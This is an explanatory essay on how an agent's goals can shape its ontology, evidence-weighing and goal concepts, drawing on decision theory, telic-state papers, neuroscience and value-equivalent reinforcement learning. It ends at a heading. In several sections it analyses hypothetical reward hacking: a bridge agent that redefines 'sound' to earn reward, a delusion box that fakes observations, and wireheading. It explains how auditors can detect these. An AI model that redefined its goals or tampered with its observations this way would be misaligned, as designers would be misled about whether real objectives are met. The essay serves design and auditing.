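# How an agent's goals shape the way it revises its world model

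## The one-way picture of beliefs and goals, and four ways it fails

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a rat in a maze, or a program that plays chess. Most accounts of agents separate their beliefs about the world from their goals. Evidence changes the beliefs, and the goals determine how the agent acts on them. But an agent's goals can also affect which features of the world it distinguishes, what it looks at, how much weight it gives to what it sees, and how it interprets the words of the goal itself. Some of this influence is harmless and even necessary, since no agent can represent everything, but some of it lets an agent count its goal as achieved when it isn't. Anyone who designs or judges such an agent needs to be able to distinguish these two kinds of influence.

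AI researchers usually call an agent's body of beliefs its world model. The agent uses it to predict what will happen, including what follows from its own actions. Researchers apply the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it used for models of physical dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines it more strictly, starting from the loop in which an agent observes, acts and observes again. Because the true state of the world is mostly hidden, a world model in this sense needs an estimate of the hidden state, an account of how that state produces observations, and an account of how it changes when the agent acts. A bridge inspector, for example, would need to estimate the bridge's condition and know how that condition sets off alarms and how a repair would change it.

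A world model also has an ontology, which is the set of states, objects and distinctions it uses. One inspector may recognise only "sound" and "damaged", while another may recognise forty kinds of corrosion. The agent's objective is defined using concepts from the same ontology, and these are called goal concepts, such as "sound bridge" or "patient recovered". The goal therefore depends on the ontology, and an agent that replaces its ontology may find that its old goal no longer has a definite meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this problem an ontological crisis.

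Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, expresses goals as numbers. The agent receives a number, called a reward, at each step. A policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and a value function gives the total future reward to expect from each state. For example, an agent might look after a road bridge. It receives one unit of reward for each day the bridge is sound and none for each day it is damaged. Each morning the agent can leave the bridge alone or order a repair, which subtracts half a unit of reward and makes the bridge sound for that day. One policy would be to order a repair after an alarm. The value function would be higher for a sound bridge than for a damaged one, because a bridge that is sound today will probably be sound tomorrow.

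### Beliefs from evidence, utilities from the agent

The one-way picture is the view that an agent revises its beliefs on evidence alone and then applies its goals to the result. Its best-known formal version is the decision theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, Savage separates states, the features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, from outcomes, the good or bad things that matter to it. Beliefs attach to states and desires attach to outcomes. An act *f* assigns an outcome to every state, and its expected utility is

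U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s)

where P(s) is the probability of state *s* and u(f(s)) is the utility of what the act brings about in that state. Say the bridge agent starts the day 70 per cent confident that the bridge is sound. Leaving it alone has an expected utility of 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7. A repair yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in either state. So the agent leaves the bridge alone.

Probability and utility interact here only when they are multiplied. If the reward for a sound bridge doubled, P would not change. One of Savage's axioms, P4, ensures this by requiring that a person who would rather stake a small prize on one event than on another make the same choice when the prize is large, since the prize has no effect on how likely the events are. Savage needed the axiom to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. The theory assumes the separation of belief from desire as a condition on rational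 preference, and does not show that any actual agent meets it. The philosopher David Lewis tried to prove that an agent becomes incoherent as it learns if its desires must always match its beliefs about what is good. Several critics have since described links between belief and desire that his proof does not rule out.

Engineers have built the same order of events into software. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys agents that pass each new percept to a belief revision function, which checks it for conflict with existing beliefs. A second function then generates desires from the updated beliefs, and a filter keeps the ones that look achievable, so desires take no part in revising beliefs. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025), there is a similar asymmetry in reinforcement learning, where the designer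 defines the states without reference to reward, while reward depends on the state. The paper traces this practice back through Savage to David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought".

What does change beliefs, on this picture, is Bayes' rule. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000. Certain eye features appear in 70 per cent of people with the condition and 7 per cent of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 10. Seeing these features raises the odds from about 0.000067 to about 0.00067, so the condition is still very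 unlikely despite the strong evidence. The rule's only inputs are the prior and the likelihoods, so it does not take into account what anyone wants to be true.

Now an alarm goes off on the bridge. The probability of an alarm is 0.2 if the bridge is sound and 0.8 if it is damaged, so the likelihood ratio for "sound" is 0.25. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, gives posterior odds of 0.58, which is a 0.37 probability that the bridge is sound. The agent uses the reward only in the last step, when it compares leaving the bridge alone, now worth 0.37, with a repair, still worth 0.5, and orders the repair.

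### Where goals can enter

In two-way coupling, goals also influence how the agent revises its beliefs and ontology. They can affect four things: the distinctions the agent draws, what it observes, how it weighs evidence and chooses between models, and what its goal concept means. None of these influences is inherently corrupt, since a sensible designer would want some form of each.

The easiest failure to accept is that goals influence which distinctions an agent draws. Amir and colleagues compare a person crossing a busy road, who needs to represent the pedestrian signal, with a person hailing a taxi on the same road, who needs to represent which vehicles are free. Savage's own theory also requires distinctions that depend on the agent's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his outcomes must be specific enough to include everything that matters to their evaluation.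 If lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, then "I drink lemonade" is too coarse, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". So the agent's desires shape the ontology before any state gets a probability, and even Savage's theory is not entirely one-way. This influence is only goal relevance, which means it affects which features the agent represents or observes without favouring any answer about them. For example, an agent that keeps track of cracks because it cares about soundness can still discover one.

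Observation is also partly a matter of goals, and here the one-way picture openly allows it. Looking for evidence is an act like any other, and it is worth its price if it improves the decision that follows. Before the alarm, a perfect inspection would raise the bridge agent's expected reward from 0.7 to 0.85: seven times in ten it would find a sound bridge and collect 1, and otherwise it would repair and collect 0.5. The agent should therefore pay up to 0.15 for the inspection. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent which maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. One side effect is an uneven model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that the experience an agent gathers in pursuit of a task improves its model's accuracy in the regions that are critical to its decisions, and presumably the rest stays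 vague. (What an observer sees may also depend on the theory she already holds, which philosophers of science call theory-laden observation.)

In the harmful form, an agent picks its observations for the answer they give. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses an extreme version due to Ring and Orseau, the "delusion box", a device that alters observations from the environment before they reach the agent. Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent will use the box, because it receives a constant reward of 1 if it does and an average of less than 1 if it does not. Good's theorem doesn't protect against this, because the agent's utility depends on the observations themselves and need not drop if the bridge falls down.

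Goals can legitimately influence how much evidence an agent requires, and people easily confuse this with bias. The bridge agent repairs when its probability for "sound" drops below 0.5, a threshold that comes from the cost of a repair. If a damaged bridge could kill people, the threshold ought to be far higher, perhaps 0.99. Raising it makes the agent require more evidence before it leaves the bridge alone, but doesn't change its probabilities. Preference-driven bias, by contrast, shifts belief towards a state because that state is better for the agent. Psychologists study the human version as motivated reasoning. The same bias can affect the choice between models, when two fit the data about equally well and the agent adopts the one that forecasts more reward.

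Better prediction does not settle the remaining question of what the goal concept means. An agent could learn everything about metal fatigue and still have to decide whether a bridge with a slowly growing internal flaw counts as "sound", a question its designers may never have considered. An agent that learns cannot avoid some revision of meaning. The danger is a self-serving ontology, a set of concepts that the agent adopts because they make its goals look better met, even though they predict no better than the old ones.

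### The same alarm, handled three ways

One faulty version of the bridge agent dislikes bad news and takes the square root of the likelihood ratio when an alarm goes off, so that 0.25 becomes 0.5. Its posterior odds are 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.17, a probability of 0.54. Another version applies Bayes' rule correctly but has redefined "sound" as "no visible crack". Suppose that sound bridges never show a crack, that a quarter of damaged bridges do, and that the alarm is equally likely to go off whether or not the damage is visible. Out of 1,000 bridges, 700 are sound and 300 are damaged. The alarm goes off on 140 of the sound bridges and 240 of the damaged ones, 60 of which show a crack. So 320 of the 380 bridges with alarms, or 84 per cent, have no visible crack.

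| How the agent handles the alarm | Its probability for "sound" | What it does | Share of these bridges that are "sound" in its own sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.37 | Repairs | 0.37 |
| Square root of the likelihood ratio | 0.54 | Leaves alone | 0.37 |
| Bayes' rule, with "sound" redefined | 0.84 | Leaves alone | 0.84 |

A test of prediction compares the second column with the last. The agent that takes the square root expects about 205 of the 380 bridges to be sound, and inspectors find 140. With enough bridges, the gap is obvious. The agent that redefined its goal expects 320 bridges without visible cracks, and inspectors find 320. It can also predict alarms, repair bills and collapses as accurately as before, because its world model still includes "damaged" and only the meaning of "sound", the word that earns the reward, has changed. A test of prediction takes the meanings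 of the agent's words as given, so it cannot detect this change. To find it, somebody has to compare the bridges that the designers would call sound with the bridges that the agent counts as sound. Among those with alarms, the two lists differ by 180.

The bias is preference-driven when the agent damps only unwelcome news. An agent that took the square root of every likelihood ratio would also underreact to good news. A day without an alarm would take it to 0.82 instead of the correct 0.90. An agent with no stake in the bridge might learn this slowly, so the square root alone doesn't prove that a preference caused the bias.

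Behaviour doesn't distinguish the cases either. Both faulty agents leave the bridge alone, and so would an agent with the correct belief of 0.37 that put the cost of a repair at 0.7. A similar problem arises in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a rival to Savage's in which beliefs and desires attach to the same propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in Jeffrey's system, one set of preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. An auditor who watches only what the agent does may be unable to tell whether its beliefs or its values are at fault, and has to examine its beliefs and concepts directly.

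The difference between a biased belief and a self-serving ontology is similar to one Davis (2021) draws between two kinds of preference in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*. An agent may care how well its model predicts some particular data, even data that would not interest anyone else. Or it may care about a feature of the model itself. The first preference is goal relevance, and under it the data can still turn out badly for the agent. The second invites what Davis calls wireheading, in which an agent changes its map to show a valuable territory when it should be using the map to improve the territory. In a later summary, Davis gives the example of a person who wants to be pretty and funny and redefines both words so that they apply.

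Davis also argues that such categories normally make predictions worse, which seems to conflict with the redefining agent's accurate predictions. In Davis's example, a factory sorts blue egg-shaped objects, which contain vanadium, from red cubes, which do not. Before a worker knows an object's category, guesses about its features have an expected squared error of 13.63. Knowing the category reduces the error to 1.38 if the categories are compact and natural, but only to 4.12 if their boundaries are gerrymandered. The bridge agent avoids this problem by keeping the old distinction for its predictions and using the new one for its reward. If it had discarded the old distinction, it would have grouped bridges that have hidden damage with sound ones and predicted collapses less accurately, and a test of prediction could have detected the redefinition.

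One reader of the post objected that an unusual category deceives nobody if its user is open about the boundary. Davis replied that whether a label misleads depends on what people take it to mean, and that choosing a category that conceals information can be equivalent to lying a fixed share of the time. In the bridge example, the reader's objection holds for communication. An agent that reports "84 per cent sound, meaning free of visible cracks" has misled nobody about the state of the steel, but it still collects reward for 180 bridges that its designers would have sent for repair.

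## How goals settle which distinctions an agent draws

The agent that redefined "sound" had all the distinctions it needed but attached its reward to the wrong one. According to one view, goals also help create the distinctions an agent draws, so two situations count as different states because the difference matters to something the agent wants. Few people would deny a weak version of this view, in which goals select some features of the world from a larger set. In a stronger version, there is no larger set, and states exist only relative to a goal.

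### From experiences to telic states

The telic-state framework of Amir and colleagues is the most explicit form of the stronger claim. "Telic" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. The framework first appeared in a workshop paper, *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023), which uses the example of "fire", a concept that people form because they want warmth and several otherwise different things provide it.

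The framework starts without any states. An agent observes something, acts, observes again and so on, and an experience is a finite sequence of these events:

h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. For a rat in a maze, an experience might be a left turn, a wall, a right turn and the smell of food. Neither the rat nor the maze is fully predictable, so the framework deals mostly with experience distributions, which give the probability of every possible experience. A goal is a preference order over these distributions. Given any two of them, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. A hungry rat prefers distributions in which it is likely to reach food, and the same rat, when thirsty, ranks the same distributions by how likely it is to reach water.

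A telic state is a class of distributions between which the agent, given its goal, is indifferent. In symbols,

S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences, ~_g is indifference under the goal *g*, and the slash means that the second divides the first into classes. Indifference is transitive here (if A ties with B and B with C, then A ties with C), so every distribution belongs to exactly one class.

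Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a walk to the park. There are six routes from home, and someone who only wants to get to the park has no reason to tell them apart, so all six make up one telic state. Then the walker decides to pick up a coffee on the way. Only some of the routes pass the café, so the state splits into two, one for the routes with coffee and one for those without. The new distinction comes only from the change of goal, since the streets are the same and the walker has learned nothing new about them.

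Telic states can be very coarse. Suppose the bridge agent wakes up 50 per cent confident that its bridge is sound, and that its goal is expected reward. Leaving the bridge alone is worth 0.5 that day, and so is a repair. The two policies therefore belong to the same telic state, although one of them leaves traffic on a damaged bridge half the time and the other never does. An agent that could represent nothing except telic states would be unable to predict the damage. (Value equivalence applies a similar standard to whole models, which count as the same if they give the same value calculations.)

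Telic states can also be too fine. If the walker chooses a route at random, a 50 per cent chance of coffee and a 51 per cent chance are different telic states. The framework therefore lets the agent ignore any difference in probability up to a threshold, ε. But indifference up to a threshold isn't transitive. With ε at 0.1, a 50 per cent chance of coffee ties with 58 per cent, and 58 ties with 66, but 50 doesn't tie with 66, so the chances no longer fall into separate classes. Fixed cut-offs would restore the classes, and the framework's main worked example uses them, but somebody has to choose where they go, because the goal of getting coffee doesn't determine that.

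### What the framework holds fixed

The probability of an experience depends partly on the world and partly on the agent:

P(h) = Π e(oᵢ | all earlier events) × π(aᵢ | all earlier events and oᵢ)

Here *e* is the agent's model of its environment, which gives the probability of each new observation, and π is its policy. Amir and colleagues hold *e* fixed in the 2025 paper, so the agent can move from one telic state to another only by changing its policy. They explicitly set aside how the agent acquires or updates its environment model.

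This leaves most of belief revision unexplained. Suppose the walker finds out that the café has closed. She still prefers routes with coffee, so the division into telic states stays the same. The news changes *e*, because routes past the café no longer lead to coffee and so move from the better state to the worse one. The framework can describe the situation before and after the news, but it has no rule for getting from one to the other. It also covers only how goals influence an agent's ontology, not how they influence its weighing of evidence, so it cannot represent a walker who goes on believing that the café is open because she wants coffee.

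The framework also takes the possible observations and actions as given. Amir and colleagues concede in the workshop paper that this replaces the problem of explaining states with that of explaining what the agent can sense and do, but they suggest that goals may shape those too, and cite work on motivated perception. This assumption matters when an agent gets a new instrument. If a bridge inspector starts to use an ultrasonic probe, her experiences include new readings that her old preference order doesn't rank. Someone has to extend that order, which is the problem de Blanc called an ontological crisis.

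An agent constructs its telic states from its goal, and Amir and colleagues note that further observations need not make it surer which one it is in. Many theories of learning instead assume that observations have hidden causes, and that a learner becomes surer of those causes as it observes more. No observation could show that the distinction "passes the café" is false, although the distinction might turn out to be useless. This is a serious limitation for an auditor. An agent that counts every bridge without visible cracks as sound has a perfectly good telic representation of the wrong goal, and the framework provides no way to identify the goal as wrong.

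### Telic controllability and the price of coarse states

An agent may be able to tell two states apart but be unable to get from one to the other. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) calls a set of telic states telic-controllable if the agent can start from its default policy and reach every state in the set through a finite number of policy changes, each no larger than a limit δ. The size of a change is given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

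In one example, an agent in a corridor starts at position 0 and takes 30 random steps. It wants to finish between 1 and 3, where there might be food, and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1, where it might get a puff of air. Its policy sets the mean and standard deviation of its steps. The defaults are 0 and 1, which give it about a 14 per cent chance of finishing in each region. With ε at 0.1, there are three telic states. One contains the policies that are at least 10 percentage points more likely to reach the food than the air puff, another contains those for which the reverse is true, and the third contains the rest.

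The agent can change its policy by up to one bit per step, and at first it can reach both outer states. The designers then move the centre of the food region from 2 to 2.5 and report that the food state is now too far away. Their algorithm splits the food state. It finds the policy nearest to that state that the agent can still reach, builds a new telic state around that policy, and ranks the new state above the default state and below the food state. The agent moves to this intermediate state first and can reach the food state from there.

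However, the reported numbers don't fit the set-up. The intermediate policy has an average step of 1.37, which over 30 steps would carry the agent to about 41, far beyond both regions. The food should also have stayed within reach, according to the paper's own formula. A policy with an average step of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.6 reaches the moved region 24 per cent of the time and the air puff 10 per cent of the time, using only 0.28 bits per step. The example explains the definition well enough, but it is poor evidence for how the algorithm behaves.

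The trade-off doesn't depend on those numbers. Finer states are generally easier to reach. When ε is small, the agent counts a slight improvement as a new state, so a small change of policy is enough to reach the next one, but the agent has to keep track of finer differences. An agent with coarse states has less to represent, but may need a more complex policy than it can manage to get from one state to the next. In Amir and colleagues' chess example, "checkmate" is of little use as a goal in the opening because nobody can plan that far ahead, while "develop the pieces and control the centre" divides positions in a way that a player can act on.

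Strictly speaking, the algorithm returns a new goal. In the corridor this is harmless, since the agent still ranks the food above the intermediate state. But Amir and colleagues also propose that, other things being equal, agents with limited resources should prefer goals whose states they can control. This is sensible advice for choosing subgoals but dangerous when applied to the objective itself, because "no visible crack" is much easier to bring about than "sound". A bridge agent might reasonably adopt "no visible crack" as a step towards "sound", but if it could then drop "sound" because it was hard to reach, the preference for controllable states would have led it to a self-serving ontology. A designer who uses such an algorithm should let it add states below the original objective but never remove the objective from the top.

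### Concepts grouped by purpose

The telic framework borrows its account of concepts from Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of the sixth or seventh century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011), he held that only particular things are real, each lasting for a moment, and that universals such as blueness are fictions needed for thought and language. A later follower, Paṇḍit Aśoka, joked that anyone who sees five fingers and believes in a sixth thing called "fingerhood" might as well believe in horns on his own head.

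If there is no cuphood, something else must explain why people call so many different objects cups. On the reading Amir and colleagues adopt, a thirsty person groups them together because any of them will do for drinking, and the objects have no deeper similarity. In Dharmakīrti's own theory, a concept refers only to the exclusion of what is other, so "cup" separates some things from everything that isn't a cup. Prueitt (2016) adds in *Carving out Conventional Worlds* that for Dharmakīrti such concepts still guide successful action in everyday life.

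Dharmakīrti's test of whether something is real is *arthakriyā*, its power to bring about effects. Scholars disagree about how far this test depends on human purposes. John Dunne's *Foundations of Dharmakīrti's Philosophy*, the book on which Amir and colleagues rely, translates the term as "telic function". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dharmakīrti* warns against reading him as a pragmatist for whom things are whatever people use them for. Some commentators explained the term through human goals, with examples such as fire's power to heat food. Dharmakīrti himself often applied it to seeds that produce sprouts, and he meant that anything real must be able to cause something, whether or not people care about it.

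This objection counts against the view that purposes make things what they are, but not against goal relevance, the view that purposes guide how people group things. Thirst leads someone to sort objects into cups and non-cups, but whether a particular object holds water depends on the object.

In 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described ad hoc categories, which people make up to serve a purpose, such as "things to take from one's home during a fire". Children, pets and photograph albums have little in common apart from belonging on that list. Barsalou found that people nonetheless rate some members as better examples than others, just as they rate a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. In 1985 he found that people judged examples of goal-derived categories by how close they came to an ideal and how often they had met them in that role. The ideal for "foods to eat on a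 diet", for instance, is to have no calories. Resemblance to the average member, which was one of the things that mattered for ordinary categories such as birds, didn't matter for goal-derived ones.

These categories don't replace ordinary ones. Barsalou also found that people hold ad hoc categories less firmly in memory than common ones. A person who grabs the cat and the photographs on the way out of a burning house still knows that only one of them is an animal. This favours the weak version of the claim about goals and states. People seem to have a fairly stable stock of concepts and can build new groupings from it when they need them for a goal.

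### Thick concepts

The purpose of a category like "things to take from a burning house" is easy to state separately from the things in it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is always possible. Words such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate something without describing it much, while "cruel", "brave" and "treacherous" seem to do both. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called the second group thick concepts. The facts determine whether such a word applies, and when it does, it usually gives people a reason to act.

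R. M. Hare thought that "cruel" combines a neutral description, perhaps "deliberately causing suffering", with a condemnation, and that someone who doesn't share the condemnation can still use the description to find the same acts. John McDowell objected in 1981 that the acts people call cruel may have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms. A surgeon deliberately causes pain and isn't cruel, while someone who fails to answer a letter may be. If McDowell is right, an outsider who had learned a list of past cases would not know how to apply the word to new ones without some grasp of why its users care about it.

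Simon Blackburn replied that people may react in the same way to things that share no neutral feature, as they do to jokes, without detecting any special property in them. Even if Blackburn is right about what "cruel" refers to, McDowell's practical point still holds, since a neutral list of what is funny would not help an outsider much either. In 2009, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise that analyses some thick concepts as an evaluation plus an incomplete description. The description gives the general kind of feature that makes an act good or bad, and the evaluation determines exactly which features those are.

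Goal concepts are often at least a little thick. Whether a patient has "recovered" depends partly on which abilities are worth having back. On Hare's view, a designer can write a neutral test for recovery and check the agent against it. McDowell's view implies that any such test will eventually misclassify a new case, so the agent also needs a model of what doctors and patients care about. The agent can model those values without holding them. Williams allowed that a sympathetic observer could learn to follow a community's use of a thick concept without sharing its outlook. So even on McDowell's view, the boundary of "recovered" depends on the outlook of the people who use the word, and the prospect of more reward doesn't justify an agent in loosening it.

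### What happens in people's brains when the goal changes

The telic papers contain little evidence that real agents work this way. Amir and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. They assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three preferences, for large drops over small ones, short delays over long ones and right over left, and fitted the weights to its behaviour. The real rats put more weight on large drops and short delays than simulated rats that chose at random, with no significant difference for side. This confirms that rats prefer larger and quicker rewards, but it doesn't show that a rat's internal states follow the boundaries of its goal, which would require measuring those states directly.

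In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021), volunteers imagined they had crashed a cargo plane on a desert island and could escape either by lighting a fire to attract rescuers or by anchoring a boat until morning. On the first day of the study, they rated how useful 120 everyday objects would be for each goal. A wooden chair is good for burning, for example, and a safe is good for anchoring. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.12). On the second day, the volunteers lay in a brain scanner and imagined using each object for one goal or the other. In some trials they chose between two objects. The analysis included 30 of the 41 people recruited.

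Usefulness for the current goal predicted people's choices, but usefulness for the other goal and the object's price did not. The researchers also compared pairs of objects, checking whether differences in usefulness matched differences in brain activity patterns. In several parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, objects that were similarly useful for the current goal produced similar patterns. The researchers found no such match for the other goal. This held even when people only imagined using an object and had nothing to decide.

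The researchers also tested whether the brain represents usefulness the same way under different goals. They trained a classifier to tell useful objects from useless ones from brain activity under one goal, then tried it under the other. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in judging value, the classifier was right 52.0 per cent of the time across goals and 51.8 per cent within a goal, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, it was right 54.3 per cent of the time within a goal and no better than chance across goals. These effects are small, and a direct statistical comparison did not establish that the regions differ.

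Castegnetti and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex reorganises its representation of objects when the goal changes. But all their results are also compatible with the one-way picture. Someone with fixed beliefs about what burns and what sinks would still assign each object a new value under a new goal, and a brain region that registers value would show the same patterns. Activity in the visual areas identified an object whichever goal was in force, which seems to support the one-way picture. This support is only partial, because some of those areas also tracked how useful an object was, including for the goal that didn't currently apply.

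In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which people had to work out which distinctions to draw. In each block of trials, the 33 participants learned which of two fruits each cartoon character preferred. The characters differed in colour, stripe direction and mouth direction. Only two of these features determined the preferred fruit, and participants weren't told which two. A block ended after a run of 8 to 12 correct answers, or after 80 trials.

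A learner who treats every combination of the three features as a separate state has eight states to learn about. One who ignores the irrelevant feature has only four. Both can use the same rule to update the value *Q* of choosing a fruit *a* in a state *s*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r − Q(s, a))

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the correction. After 16 trials the eight-state learner has seen each state twice on average, while the four-state learner has seen each one four times and should know more about it. The researchers worked out which learner better matched each participant's choices in each block. Over the whole experiment the four-state learner won 212 of 449 blocks. Most participants looked like eight-state learners in their first block and like four-state learners in their last, and those who used four states more often also learned faster.

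The brain scans are the best evidence here that a goal can affect the distinctions people draw as well as the values they assign. The researchers could read a feature from brain activity less accurately when it was irrelevant to the current rule, both in visual areas and in parts of the prefrontal cortex. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was also more active in blocks where people seemed to be using four states. The strength of its connection with the visual cortex predicted how fast people learned, but the association between connection strength and the use of four states was only a non-significant trend.

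Scans of this kind can't show what causes what, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 22 of the same people. Participants lay in the scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, earning more money the larger it grew. They didn't know that the disc's size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for one of the cartoon features, such as a colour. After two sessions, they played 16 more blocks of the fruit task outside the scanner. The rewarded feature was relevant in half of these blocks and irrelevant in the rest.

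| Blocks after the training | Blocks that fit the four-state learner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded feature relevant to the rule | 123 of 176 | 70 per cent |
| Rewarded feature irrelevant to the rule | 90 of 176 | 51 per cent |

Practice can't explain the gap, because the same people played both kinds of block in the same session. The gap also doesn't depend on treating eight blocks from one person as independent, since a person-by-person comparison gave the same result. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore fairly good, but it has some limits. The claim that someone was using four states is an inference from a fitted model, and the model was given the two relevant features, which no participant knew at the start of a block. Cortese and colleagues also leave open whether reward helps people build a simpler set of states or only choose between sets they already have.

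How people choose matters a good deal for anyone who wants to copy the mechanism. The researchers' first model of the task ran four learners side by side, the eight-state one and a four-state one for each pair of features, and gave each a weight

wⱼ = exp(−Eⱼ/ν) / Σₖ exp(−Eₖ/ν)

where Eⱼ is a running average of learner *j*'s squared errors in predicting reward, and ν determines how sharply the model favours the best predictor. With ν at 0.1, two learners with average errors of 0.10 and 0.25 would get weights of 0.82 and 0.18. A set of states wins influence in this model by predicting reward accurately. If the weights depended on how much reward each learner expected, an optimistic set of states would win whether or not it was right. The two models differ by one term, and only the first gives the agent a reason to drop a flattering ontology. Whether people do anything like this is uncertain,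 since the combined model described their choices less well than the simple learners did.

The neurofeedback result fits the harmless kind of influence. The money gave participants no information about which fruit was correct, and it made them more likely to use a feature when that feature mattered. When it didn't matter, their use of four states showed no significant change from the later blocks of the first experiment. In the fruit task, participants found out after every choice whether they were right, which probably helped them ignore a feature they had been paid to represent.

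## Checking what a goal-trained model keeps and what it drops

The volunteers in the fruit task could still see a feature that the current rule ignored, so they could use it once the rule changed. An AI agent that learns its whole world model in pursuit of one goal may not be able to do this. If two situations have always had the same value under that goal, the agent may never have learned to tell them apart or to predict which will come next. Designers who might later change or correct the goal need to know what the model has left out.

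### When two models count as the same

Many agents that plan use their world model for one basic calculation, which estimates how good a state is by looking a step ahead. The Bellman operator performs this calculation. For a policy π and any function *v* that gives each state a number, it returns

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here the policy supplies the action *a*, the model supplies the reward *r* and the next state *s′*, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Suppose the bridge is sound, the agent leaves it alone for a reward of 1, and its model gives a 90 per cent chance that the bridge will be sound tomorrow. If *v* is 10 for a sound bridge and 4 for a damaged one, and γ is 0.9, the result is 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4) = 9.46. Applying the operator repeatedly makes any starting *v* converge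 to the value function of π.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if both models give the same T_π[v] for every policy π and function *v* in those sets. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it to get these calculations right. They prove that the usual approach, fitting the model as closely as possible to observed transitions, can produce a model that gets the calculations wrong even when the agent could have represented one that gets them all right.

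Each pairing of a policy with a function adds an equation that the model must satisfy in every state. The true model satisfies all of them, so a new policy or function can only rule out wrong models. With four states and two actions there are eight state-action pairs, and each needs three probabilities, since the fourth is whatever is left over from 1. That makes 24 free numbers if the rewards are known. Grimm and colleagues prove that *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions leave at most

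|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

free numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. "Independent" means roughly that none of them is a mixture of the others. Two policies and two functions leave at most 4 × (8 − 4) = 16. Two policies and four functions leave 4 × (8 − 8) = 0, so only the true model remains. Two policies are enough because between them they can try both actions in every state. (The bound ignores the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so the real number can be lower.)

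Few designers would want to go that far, since a model with no freedom left has to represent everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) propose a weaker requirement in *Proper Value Equivalence*. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives each policy in the set its true value function. Even when the set contains every possible policy, many models can meet this requirement, and planning with any of them produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment. These models can differ on features that don't affect value. If the colour of passing cars never affects the reward, even indirectly, a properly value-equivalent model can have the cars change colour at random.

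### What a change of goal exposes

That guarantee holds only for the reward that defined the value functions. Suppose a repair can end in one of two ways. In outcome A the contractor welds a plate over the damage, and in outcome B the contractor bolts one on. Both are worth 10. In reality A happens 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, but the agent's model has the two probabilities the wrong way round. The expected value is 10 on either account, so training on value finds no error to correct. (A and B also belong to the same telic state.)

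Then the designers learn that bolted plates work loose, and B becomes worth 0. The true expected value of the repair is now 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the model's estimate is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If another contractor offers a repair that is reliably worth 5, the agent switches and loses 4 on average each time.

The model went wrong because it was trained on a function that gives A and B the same value, so training couldn't determine their probabilities. One function that valued them differently would have been enough, because with A worth 10 and B worth 0, only a probability of 0.9 for A gives the right answer. The error isn't preference-driven bias, since the same model would have given 9 where the truth was 1 if A had lost its value instead. Training can also tilt a model towards high reward, but that is a different fault.

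The agent that redefined "sound" as "no visible crack" still used the old distinction in its predictions. If its designers had trained its model only to predict reward under the new definition, the model would have needed to represent hidden damage only insofar as it leads to visible cracks later. An auditor might then notice the wrong goal, restore the right one, and find that the agent can't recognise the bridges it should repair. Training a model only for a narrow goal can therefore make that goal hard to correct, even if it doesn't bias any of the agent's beliefs.

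### MuZero and unfamiliar policies

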